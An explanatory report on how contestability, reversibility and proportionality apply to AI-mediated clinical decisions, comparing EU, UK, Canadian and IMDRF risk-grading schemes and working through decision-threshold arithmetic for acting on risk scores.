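# Contestability, Reversibility and Proportionality in AI-Mediated Clinical Decisions

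## What an AI-mediated clinical decision is, and what the three principles ask of it

An AI-mediated clinical decision is a decision about a patient's care that an AI system makes, recommends or materially shapes. The system's output may be a label on an image, a risk score, a ranked list of treatments or a command to an insulin pump. It may also inform a coverage decision, in which an insurer or public payer decides whether to pay for a treatment. A tool that only transcribes a consultation falls outside the definition, unless it omits a symptom from the note and the next clinician acts on the incomplete record.

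Clinical AI systems make mistakes, as clinicians do, and three design principles are meant to limit the harm. Contestability lets patients and clinicians challenge an output, reversibility lets someone undo its effects, and proportionality keeps the response in line with the stakes. These are rough definitions, and each principle is easy to confuse with something weaker.

### From output to decision

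Software that assesses skin lesions might take a photograph, perhaps with the patient's age, and produce a score such as a 12% probability of cancer. To turn that score into a recommendation, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability of a condition above which acting is expected to do more good than harm. This patient would be referred for a biopsy if the threshold were 10%, but the lesion would be labelled benign if it were 20%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the clinical decision before the patient arrives.

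The clinician may then accept the label, look further (with a magnifying lens or a colleague's opinion), or override it by making a different decision. Acceptance does not always reflect her own judgement, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An action follows, such as discharge, follow-up or removal of the lesion, and then an entry in the record, for example "benign lesion, patient reassured".

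That entry can outlast everything else, and the next doctor reads it as a finding and may not know that software produced it. An error can enter at any of these points, through a blurred photograph, a badly chosen threshold, a hurried acceptance or a misleading note. Repairing one does not repair the others, so correcting the record still leaves the biopsy undone.

### How much the system decides alone

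The legal scholar van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, sorts medical AI by how much of the decision it leaves to people. Assisting systems offer a suggestion that a health professional can accept or reject. Her example is a skin-lesion tool that shows the clinician both the original image and its classification, and the clinician then makes the diagnosis.

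Partly automated systems make decisions but request human input in certain cases. For example, one sorts diagnostic images into positive and negative and shows a professional only the borderline ones. Fully automated systems, in principle, make decisions without any human involvement. For example, an AI insulin system would combine glucose readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and hand-gesture sensing, learn the wearer's habits, and deliver insulin accordingly.

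Van Kolfschooten's 2024 statement that full automation was "still not entirely possible" is now dated. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) treats autonomous systems as an emerging clinical reality and cites a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah.

A system's label may not describe how a particular patient's decision was made. In the image-sorting example, no human looks at a scan that the software classifies as negative with high confidence, so that patient's decision is fully automated, whatever the product's label. An assisting tool can also become fully automated in practice if clinicians always agree with it. Anyone grading a system should therefore ask what share of patients have their evidence reviewed by a person, and which patients do not.

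### Contestability

Contestability is the practical ability of a patient or clinician to challenge an output or decision, have it reconsidered, and get it changed if it is wrong. A process can provide some of these without the others. If nobody reads the messages sent to a complaints address, patients can challenge a decision there but won't get it reconsidered. A reviewer without authority over the decision can reconsider it but not change it.

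Contestability came into AI design partly through mental health. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), Hirsch and colleagues proposed it as a design principle in 2017 while working on a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapist was both the expert user and the person under assessment, and the fear was that someone would use the output "as a blunt assessment tool". Hirsch and colleagues suggested testing the model to make it more accurate; making its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace results; training users; and continuing to monitor for systemic faults. These strategies all help the therapist, but none gives the patient a way to object.

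A 2019 Australian government discussion paper proposed that a person affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. Lyons and colleagues believe it was the first government framework to make contestability a separate principle. In the 65 responses they analysed, respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but broadly saw it as a protection for individuals that should work much as it does for human decisions. Most responses came from academics and the private sector, so patients' views are largely missing.

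In 2023 the UK government made "contestability and redress" one of five principles in its white paper on AI regulation. Redress means correction, renewed access to care, compensation or another remedy for a person harmed by a decision. Under the white paper, affected people should be able to contest a harmful AI outcome "where appropriate", and regulators should clarify existing routes. The government said its approach would not create new rights or routes to redress at that stage. One of its examples was an automated triage system that gives a patient wrong advice, where unclear liability makes it harder for the patient to get redress.

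Contestability requires more than explanation, though the two are often confused. A person does need information to argue with a decision, and *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports a demanding standard from the scholar Sarra, under which an explanation must cover both how the system reached its result and why that result is justified in the case at hand. But a patient can understand a decision perfectly and still have nobody to take an objection to. *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) goes further and argues that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability as a goal for expert decision-support systems.

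Computer scientists also write about "recourse", a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. Lyons and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the decision was correct. For example, a clinic offers recourse when it tells a patient that an operation becomes available below a certain weight, but a patient who replies that the clinic recorded someone else's weight is contesting the decision.

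Patients consent before a decision is made, and a patient who agrees to let software read a scan has not agreed to live with a wrong reading. Yu writes that "consent is not contestability" and adds that even a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. If a hospital no longer employs anyone to read the scan unaided, a patient who refuses the software gets no reading.

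Human oversight refers to the arrangements by which a person monitors an AI system and can intervene in what it does. Yu argues that to provide oversight, a clinician must not only be present but also have enough information and opportunity to understand the decision, and the power to alter, suspend or reverse its consequences. Even good oversight, however, is carried out by staff. A radiologist might override the software every day without her patients knowing there was anything to dispute. According to Alfrink and colleagues' summary, Sarra argues that a human in the loop is insufficient without an exchange of arguments between the person affected and the person in control.

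Alfrink and colleagues use "contestable" more broadly, to describe a system that is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Under this definition, patients could dispute the skin-lesion tool's 20% threshold before the clinic starts using it. This is useful because a patient who contests a single result can rarely challenge the setting that produced it. Patients still need a way to contest individual results, because even a well-debated threshold gives wrong answers for some people.

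### Reversibility

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action and its effects. The European Parliament's (2017) resolution on civil law rules for robotics has an annex with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, which calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". Under the code, robots should have a model specifying which of their actions are reversible and how to reverse them, so that users can undo unwanted steps and return to the "good" stage of their work.

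Some of what clinical software does can be reversed, roughly as an edit can be undone in a word processor. A clerk can cancel a referral, restore a prescription or delete a flag in seconds, but a surgeon cannot put back tissue that has been removed. The weeks in which a tumour grew untreated cannot be recovered either, though delay is even harder to see as an action because nothing appears to have happened.

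The code lists safety separately from reversibility, and medical examples show why the two should stay separate. Routine vaccination is very safe, even though nobody can undo it. Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose, but the overdose can still kill a patient who does not get the drug in time. A designer who treats reversibility as evidence of safety has not considered whether anyone will notice the harm soon enough to reverse it.

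When an action cannot be undone, it may still be recoverable, meaning that the patient's care can be redirected to an acceptable course. Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's thyroid gland because of a false-positive cancer result. The removal is permanent, but daily hormone tablets can keep most such patients well. The situation is therefore largely recoverable, although the patient has lost an organ unnecessarily and will take tablets for life. A missed cancer that has spread may be neither reversible nor recoverable.

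Rollback means replacing a deployed system with an earlier version of the software, or with the procedure the clinic used before the system was introduced. This protects future patients but does nothing for those whose results came from the faulty version, so a hospital may still have hundreds of old decisions to reopen after a successful rollback.

### Proportionality

Proportionality requires that an intervention suit its aim, be no more intrusive than necessary, and be justified by what is at stake. Intrusiveness is how far an intervention burdens a patient's body, liberty, privacy or choices. A blood test and a week of compulsory observation may both follow the same alarm, but the observation is far more intrusive.

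The proportionality test comes from human rights law, where it limits what states may do to people. Under the UN's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, restrictive measures must be appropriate to their protective function, "the least intrusive instrument" among those that might achieve the result, and proportionate to the interest they protect. The Human Rights Guide, an online reference, divides the assessment into three questions: whether the measure is suitable, whether a less restrictive alternative could be equally effective, and whether the public benefit outweighs the harm to the individual. In a clinic, a gentler option that catches fewer cancers is not equally effective, so its availability does not automatically rule out the harsher one. Someone then has to judge how many unnecessary operations are justified to avoid a missed cancer.

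UNESCO applied the principle to AI in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Under the recommendation, the choice to use an AI system and the choice of method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, fit the context, and rest on rigorous science. UNESCO adds in the same paragraph that "final human determination should apply" when a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, or when the decision may involve life and death.

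UNESCO's test concerns whether to use AI at all, but clinicians must also decide what to do with the output. A hospital could have excellent reasons to run a well-validated model that estimates suicide risk without being justified in detaining everyone the model flags. Proportionality also applies to safeguards. Yu would scale a patient's protection according to the system's authority, its clinical impact, the potential harm, how reversible that harm is, how urgent the case is and whether the patient has the capacity to decide.

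Proportionality is different from reducing risk as far as possible. If 20 of every 1,000 lesions are cancers, a clinic that removes all 1,000 misses no cancers but puts 980 people through unnecessary surgery, which is plainly disproportionate. A response can also fail the principle by doing too little. Sending a leaflet to a patient with a probable melanoma is unintrusive, but it is not suited to the aim, so it fails before its burden is considered.

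### Why a late success is worth little

Suppose the skin-lesion software gives a patient's mole a score of 12%, below its 20% threshold. The clinician accepts the "benign" result and discharges him. The mole changes, he complains, and the hospital responds within its standard 12 weeks. The reviewer finds that the photograph was blurred, which made the score worthless. The hospital apologises, corrects the record and removes the mole, which turns out to be a melanoma that has spread.

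This hospital followed a good procedure, in that the patient challenged the decision, a person reconsidered it, and the hospital changed it. The patient has gained a corrected record and perhaps some compensation, but the same complaint might have saved his life if the review had taken three days. The deadline for answering a clinical challenge has to depend on how fast the disease progresses, and a complaints office that sets one deadline for all cases will answer some of them too late.

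The clinician could also have booked a second photograph a few weeks later instead of discharging the patient. A 12% chance of a dangerous cancer easily justifies the small burden of one more visit, even if someone thinks it too low to justify surgery. The visit would have kept the decision open and given the patient a natural moment to object. But if he had never learned that software read his photograph, or had not known whom to tell, nobody would have corrected the error during the weeks when it could still be corrected.

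### The laws, and when they apply

Several bodies of law bear on these decisions.

- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, and its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.
- The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties by level of risk for the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers, such as hospitals, that use them.
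- The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) set safety and performance requirements for devices and laboratory tests, including software with a medical purpose.
- In the United States the Food and Drug Administration regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which leaves out some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations.
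- In the United Kingdom the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland largely follows the EU's device rules.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and assessing eligibility for public healthcare, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This second group includes medical devices if their risk class means that an outside body must assess them under device law. The postponed duties include designing systems for human oversight, so a hospital buying a diagnostic tool in December 2026 cannot yet rely on that requirement.

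Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. The amendment removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly, but left medical devices in. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the industry's trade association, complains that parallel obligations add complexity without raising standards. Removing medical devices too might have changed less than this complaint suggests. According to Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from an association of the bodies that certify devices, developers would have had to meet the same requirements either way, because legislators would otherwise have moved those requirements into device law.

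The argument is not over. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) reported that the Parliament aims to vote on its position on the device-law revision in early 2027.

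A high-risk system that reaches the market before its start date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy a new diagnostic device in 2029 that has never had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

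## Grading a decision by its stakes and by how far it can be undone

A developer or hospital should grade a decision before building anything, because the grade determines how much evidence, supervision and delay the design will need. Canada's federal government requires its own departments to do this. They must complete a risk questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still fit the system they built.

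Each grade applies to a decision in a particular setting, so one piece of software may need several grades. In a commentary on draft guidance from device regulators, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that medical software often does harm indirectly, by giving someone wrong information to act on, and that the harm depends largely on the intended use. If a dermatologist uses a lesion classifier to choose which mole to examine first, an error might cause a short delay. If the same classifier is used in a phone app, an error could lead someone with melanoma not to see a doctor at all.

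### What to find out

Grading starts with a list of the ways the decision could go wrong, including both wrongly flagging a patient and wrongly missing one. The Canadian questionnaire covers the impact on people "wrongfully included or overlooked" (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). With a skin-lesion tool, an error can lead to a biopsy for a healthy patient or to a patient with cancer being sent home, and these two errors need separate grades.

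The severity of an error is the worst result that a clinician would consider credible. Its probability has to be combined with the number of people affected. Suppose a tool assesses 10,000 lesions a year, of which 200 are cancers. If it misses 5% of the cancers and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless lesions, 10 patients go home with an untreated cancer and 1,960 have an unnecessary referral. Even a rare error can matter at high volume, since a renewal system that harms a patient in one of every 100,000 renewals will harm about 20 people over two million. Software errors also tend to occur together, because a faulty update reaches every clinic at once.

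Urgency is the time between an error and the point at which correcting it no longer helps. This may be half an hour for an emergency patient in the wrong queue, or weeks or months for a patient with a missed melanoma. The designer should compare that period with the time staff would need to notice the mistake. If noticing takes longer, the decision is irreversible in practice, even if the software allows staff to undo it.

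Dependence is how much the patient and the clinician rely on the output because they have no other way to find the right answer. It is low when a dermatologist examines every mole anyway, and high when the software's label determines which patients see the dermatologist.

It helps to ask separately what someone could undo in the order, the patient's body and the medical record. If an effect is permanent, the assessor should also note whether it is recoverable.

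Scoring each factor from 1 to 4 and adding up the results can give a minor decision a higher grade than a grave one. A system that recommends withdrawing life support in a small number of cases might score 4 for severity, 4 for irreversibility, 2 for dependence and 1 each for probability, numbers and urgency, for a total of 13. An unreliable appointment-reminder service could score 1 for severity, 1 for irreversibility, 2 for dependence, 3 for urgency and 4 each for probability and numbers, for a total of 15, so it would get more scrutiny. It is safer to let severity and irreversibility set the grade, and to allow the other factors to raise it but never lower it. Probability still matters at the start, because someone has to state how rare an error must be before it stops counting as credible.

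### The device regulators' matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published the best-known official scheme in 2014. It sorts medical software into four categories, with IV the highest, according to the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides.

| State of the patient | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
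|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical when an accurate or timely response is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious when such a response matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions or lasting harm, but the patient's life does not usually depend on its timing. In the categories along the top, an output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, as in triage, and it "informs" if it offers background or options without prompting an immediate step.

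The matrix is quick to use and accounts for how much people rely on the output, but its second axis depends on how the manufacturer describes the product. Changing "diagnoses melanoma" to "supports the assessment of suspected melanoma" moves a product from category IV to III, yet patients face the same risk if busy clinicians accept every output. The matrix also omits the number of people affected and the probability of error, and it accounts for irreversibility only through its definitions of "critical" and "serious".

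IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) is meant to help people describe software and its particular risks. In a presentation on the draft, IMDRF (2024) said the document builds on the 2014 categories without replacing them. RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the final text warns against using it as a checklist and advises manufacturers to revisit the risks as they update the software. The matrix therefore remains IMDRF's grading scheme, and the newer document helps an assessor decide which cell a product belongs in.

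### Rule 11 of the EU device regulation

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 of its Annex VIII assigns software to a class. Manufacturers declare the conformity of ordinary Class I software themselves, but an outside body must assess software in Class IIa or above.

Software is in Class IIa if it provides information that people use to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health". Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

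Rule 11 therefore makes irreversibility a legal criterion, but the boundary is not entirely clear, because the rule lists surgery under class IIb even though its effects are often permanent. An assessor has to decide whether losing a harmless mole, or a healthy thyroid, is an irreversible deterioration in health.

The bigger difficulty is the word "may", since the rule covers any decision whose impact "may cause" death. Almost any missed diagnosis may eventually cause death, so a literal reading would put most diagnostic software in Class III. Official but non-binding EU guidance avoids this by assigning a device class to each cell of the regulators' matrix. Software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation goes into Class III. Software that drives clinical management in a critical situation, or treats or diagnoses in a serious one, goes into IIb, and the remaining cells go into IIa.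 This produces a more plausible spread of classes, but like the matrix, it relies on how the manufacturer describes the product.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device law would rewrite Rule 11 and move some software into lower classes. Parliament has yet to vote on its position, so the present wording still applies. Taylor Wessing explains that certain self-certified Class I products may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk group because no outside body has to assess them. Under the current AI Act, a product moved from Class IIa to Class I could therefore avoid both outside assessment and the Act's high-risk requirements.

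### Canada's four levels

Canada's scheme comes closest to grading decisions by whether they can be undone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions by federal institutions, such as granting a benefit or a licence, even when the system only assists an official. It does not govern bedside care. The questionnaire's examples of health-related decisions are drug regulation, food safety and workplace health, so a hospital would be applying the scheme by analogy. The duties below come from the 2023 text.

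| Level | Effects the decision will often have | Who makes the final decision | Expert review before launch | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may | None | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | At least one expert | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
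| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Training requirements also increase with the level, from none at Level I to documentation alone at Level II and mandatory courses for staff at Level III. At Level IV, staff must repeat the courses periodically and the department must be able to verify attendance. At the higher levels, a person who is refused a benefit or service receives an explanation with the decision.

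This is a useful model for a hospital because each grade carries set requirements. If a committee assigns Level III, a person must make the decision and a senior official must sign off. The Government of Canada amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the progression from reversible to irreversible. It also added the risks of the system's context and data to each level's description, and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve even Level I and II systems.

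The questionnaire that assigns the level gives reversibility much less weight than these descriptions suggest. An earlier version of the guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration. The current version adds context and data risk, and the level depends on a percentage score: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV. Questions on impact account for 52 of the 169 possible points, those on data for 55, and those on the type of decision for 8. The other 54 come from questions about the project, the system and the algorithm.

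The scoring has odd results. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That puts it in Level II, where the 2023 text allows software to decide alone. A real system would also score points in other areas, but one with no data risk could reach only 114 points, or 67%, so it could never be in Level IV, even if its mistakes could be fatal.

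Planned safeguards can lower the score too. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 130 risk points would then fall from 77% to 65%, and from Level IV to Level III. (Carrying out the duties attached to a level does not lower that level afterwards. Only a new assessment can do so.)

Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. The 2025 wording offers four answers on reversibility, from "reversible" to "irreversible", but no "unknown". A team that has never investigated the effects of an error could therefore get the same score as one that has shown them to be reversible. A clinical assessor should instead treat an effect as irreversible until there is evidence that it can be reversed.

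### Article 7(2) of the AI Act

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III if the use falls within an area already listed and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria for judging that risk, none of which deals with urgency. They include how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, how intense the harm is and how many people it could affect, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether they are in a vulnerable position. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits and any existing means of redress other than claims for damages.

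Criterion (i) is the extent to which an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

The restriction requires the Commission to consider what happened to the patient, not just whether the entry on the screen can be changed. The maker of a triage tool therefore cannot argue that a wrong score is easy to correct because a nurse can change it in two seconds. If a patient has already waited three hours with a heart attack, changing the score will not repair the damage.

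In medicine, however, almost every error that matters harms health to some degree. A scheduling system might delay a physiotherapy appointment, leaving the patient with a sore knee for another week before a full recovery. Another system's error might lead a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg. Neither outcome counts as easily reversible under this criterion, so the criterion can't be used to distinguish them.

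The rule is defensible in Article 7, which is used to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a whole category of use belongs on a list. The Commission can still distinguish the knee from the leg by the intensity of the harm. The rule is less suitable for a hospital grading its own decisions. If every harm has the same grade for reversibility, the grade doesn't improve when a designer adds a second appointment or a 24-hour delay that would let staff catch the error. A hospital could keep the rule as a bar on calling any health harm "easily reversible" and still record whether the harm heals fully, leaves lasting effects that treatment can manage, or leaves the patient with no acceptable course of care.

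### Four decisions under the four schemes

Four cases show the differences. In the first, software labels a photographed mole as suspicious or benign, and a clinician decides whether to refer the patient. In the second, software renews a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets for six months without a clinician. In the third, an emergency department uses a score to set the order in which doctors see patients, though a nurse can change it. In the fourth, software predicts that a patient unconscious after a cardiac arrest will not recover and recommends withdrawing life support, and the doctors decide with the family.

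These grades are judgements, and a regulator could grade the same decisions differently. Category III is the second-highest grade in the matrix, whereas Class III is the highest under Rule 11. The Canadian column is based on the effects a decision will usually have, as the Directive's descriptions are.

| Decision | Regulators' matrix (I–IV) | Rule 11, read literally (I–III) | Rule 11 with EU guidance | Canada's levels (I–IV) | AI Act |
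|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classification | III | III | IIb | II | High-risk |
| Prescription renewal | II | III | IIa | I | High-risk |
| Emergency triage score | III | III | IIb | II | High-risk |
| Recommendation to withdraw life support | III | III | IIb | IV | High-risk |

Every system in the table has the same value in the AI Act column. Annex III names emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the other systems would qualify as devices that an outside body must assess. This classification determines which legal duties apply, but a hospital cannot use it to decide where to assign its most experienced staff.

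Only the Canadian levels put the life-support decision above the others. The matrix gives it the same category as the mole, because both situations are critical and a person makes the final decision in both. None of the schemes records how hard it would be to detect an error in the life-support case. If the doctors follow a mistaken recommendation, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the prediction. The error is irreversible and may never be discovered, so the hospital cannot rely on later complaints or outcome data to expose a bad model. The Canadian questionnaire could also give this case a different level from the Canadian descriptions. With full marks for impact and type of decision, and half of the remaining 109 points, the system would score 68%, which is Level III.

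A wrong triage score usually has only a brief effect, a longer wait, but occasionally the person waiting has sepsis and dies. Canada's levels and Rule 11 treat these rare deaths differently, because the levels describe what a decision will "often" lead to and Rule 11 covers what it "may cause". An assessor who considers only the usual effect will miss the deaths, while one who considers only the worst possible effect will put all four decisions in the top grade, since even a routine renewal can kill a patient whose kidneys have failed unnoticed.

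The schemes' grades for the renewal range from the lowest to the highest. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about what the system is renewing. High blood pressure in a stable patient might count as non-serious, but if the drug were lithium, which is toxic at doses only slightly above the useful one, the matrix category would rise from II to at least III and the guidance class from IIa to at least IIb. A developer should therefore grade renewals drug by drug. Grading too high can also harm patients. If a hospital requires a doctor to fully review every blood-pressure renewal, some patients will run out of tablets while they wait.

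The method at the start of this section would rank the withdrawal of life support first and triage second, because a credible error in triage can become fatal within minutes. The skin-lesion tool would come third, since a missed melanoma can be just as deadly but usually leaves some weeks to find it. The blood-pressure renewal would come last, provided the system excludes patients without recent kidney tests. The legal class still determines what the manufacturer must do, and a hospital cannot replace it with its own ranking, but the hospital can use the ranking to decide where to demand more than the law does.

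### When manufacturers grade their own products

All of these schemes depend on who applies them. Great Britain's device rules still follow older EU law that has no equivalent of Rule 11, and much software can enter Class I, the lowest class. The manufacturer then declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it, without outside assessment.

In September 2026, a commission advising the UK government found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI-enabled products to be Class I, which leaves a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, according to HTN's trade-press summary, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Some of these products may need more than self-registration before use. The commission's recommendations appear in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published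 by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator.

The finding shows that nobody else has checked the manufacturers' choice of class, not that the choice was wrong or that patients came to harm. A manufacturer saves time and money by choosing the lowest class, and it writes the description of intended use on which the class depends. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that takes account of clinical risk and of changes over a product's life, with light regulation for products that really are low-risk. It also proposes staged authorisation, in which selected healthcare providers would use a product under extra controls while evidence accumulates. The government has not yet responded.

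Until the rules change, a hospital should treat "Class I" as the manufacturer's opinion. Before buying a tool, it can ask for the reasoning behind the class and the exact statement of intended use, and compare both with how its staff plan to use the tool. If the manufacturer says a lesion tool offers background information, but the hospital plans to discharge patients based on a "benign" label, the declared class does not cover that decision.

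## Choosing a response no more intrusive than the risk justifies

Grading determines how much scrutiny a system needs, but staff still have to decide what to do about each patient it flags. If software marks someone as a suicide risk, a nurse could phone, a psychiatrist could bring an appointment forward, or a hospital could admit the patient involuntarily. The same score may justify a phone call but not an involuntary admission.

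### The four steps of the test

A hospital that wants to act on a risk score has to pass all four steps of the proportionality test. The first step is to check that the hospital's aim is legitimate, because the other three, on suitability, necessity and balance, assume that it is.

Preventing a patient's death is a legitimate aim, but protecting the hospital from blame does not justify detaining anyone. The two motives can be hard to tell apart because both lead to caution. The hospital should write down its aim before it buys a tool, since managers could later use a camera bought to prevent suicides in place of a night nurse. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, guidance published in February 2025, requires providers to define a tool's intended use at the procurement stage.

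Suitability depends on the response as well as the score. Even if a model picks out exactly the right patients, acting on the score does no good when the only follow-up is a letter that nobody reads.

At the necessity step, the hospital looks for a less intrusive option that would work equally well. The search should include alternatives to the software. If a nurse can learn as much by asking a patient about suicidal thoughts, the hospital may not need to run a model over years of medical records.

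Balance comes last, because a measure can be the only effective one available and still be too harsh for a small risk.

UNESCO's *A human rights approach to AI* states that the use of AI "must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim". This covers the aim and necessity steps, and the full UNESCO recommendation, described earlier, covers the other two.

In medicine, the necessity step takes the form of the rule of the least restrictive alternative. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity to consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose as effectively. NHS England likewise asks clinicians to consider whether a technology is the "most appropriate, effective and least restrictive method" of care. When the less restrictive option is slightly less effective, the rule does not determine which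 to choose, and someone has to weigh the loss in effectiveness against the reduction in restriction.

### Deriving the decision threshold

Let H be the harm of acting on a person who does not have the condition, and B the benefit of acting on a person who does. B is a net figure, because even a patient who needs to be in hospital suffers from being locked in. If a patient has the condition with probability p, acting brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. Acting is worthwhile when

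pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H/(H + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of H to B, so neither needs an absolute value. If a response does no good, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so a response that fails the suitability step also fails here.

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) are at risk. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 80 of those 100. With a specificity of 90%, it wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, is therefore 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%.

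If an unneeded phone call does one-fiftieth as much harm as a needed call does good, the ratio of harm to benefit (H:B) is 1:50 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The flagged patients' risk is well above that, so the clinic should call them. For compulsory admission the ratio might be 1:2, making the threshold 33%. Admitting everyone the tool flags would bring 160 units of benefit (80 people at 2 units each) and 990 units of harm (990 people at 1 unit each).

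The same tool could support a stronger response in a clinic where 10% of patients are at risk, because its positive predictive value there is 47%. A second assessment can also help. If the nurse who phones is as accurate as the tool and makes unrelated mistakes, she will still be worried about 64 of the 80 people at risk and 99 of the 990 others. The probability that a patient she is worried about is at risk then rises to 39%. The real figure would be lower, because an old diagnosis may mislead both the nurse and the tool.

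Even a probability of 39% would not show that admission is the right choice, because the threshold compares admission with doing nothing. Suppose that, on a common scale, admission has a harm of 100 and a benefit of 200, while daily home visits have a harm of 10 and a benefit of 150. At 39%, the expected net benefit is 17 for admission and about 52 for the visits. Moving from visits to admission adds 90 units of harm and only 50 of benefit, so admission is the better choice only when the probability is above 90/140, or about 64%.

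A good alternative therefore nearly doubles the threshold for admission. If a health service closes its home-visiting team, the threshold falls back to 33%, and detention starts to look proportionate for patients who could have stayed at home. Reviewers should ask which alternatives the hospital stopped funding before they accept that none existed. No ratio is enough to make detention lawful, because the law sets its own conditions for that.

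### What waiting is worth

The formula compares acting now with never acting. A clinician can often also wait and learn more before deciding, and this option is most valuable when the action is irreversible.

Suppose a system estimates that a patient has a 60% chance of disease. Surgery gains 10 units if the disease is present and loses 12 if it is not. The patient is above the threshold for surgery, which is 12/22, or about 55%, and operating now has an average value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Now suppose the surgeon could wait for a perfect test, and that the delay would cut the gain from 10 to 9. Only patients with the disease would then have the operation, so waiting has an average value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, more than four times the value of operating now.

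If the treatment were a tablet that the patient could stop taking, the loss from treating a healthy person might be only 1. Acting now would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, slightly more than waiting.

Acting now beats waiting for a perfect test when p > H/(H + d), where d is the benefit lost through delay. That threshold is 12/13, or 92%, for the surgery and 50% for the tablet. Irreversibility raises the threshold by increasing H, while urgency lowers it by increasing d. If the disease progressed so fast that waiting cut the gain from 10 to 2, surgery now and surgery later would both be worth 1.2.

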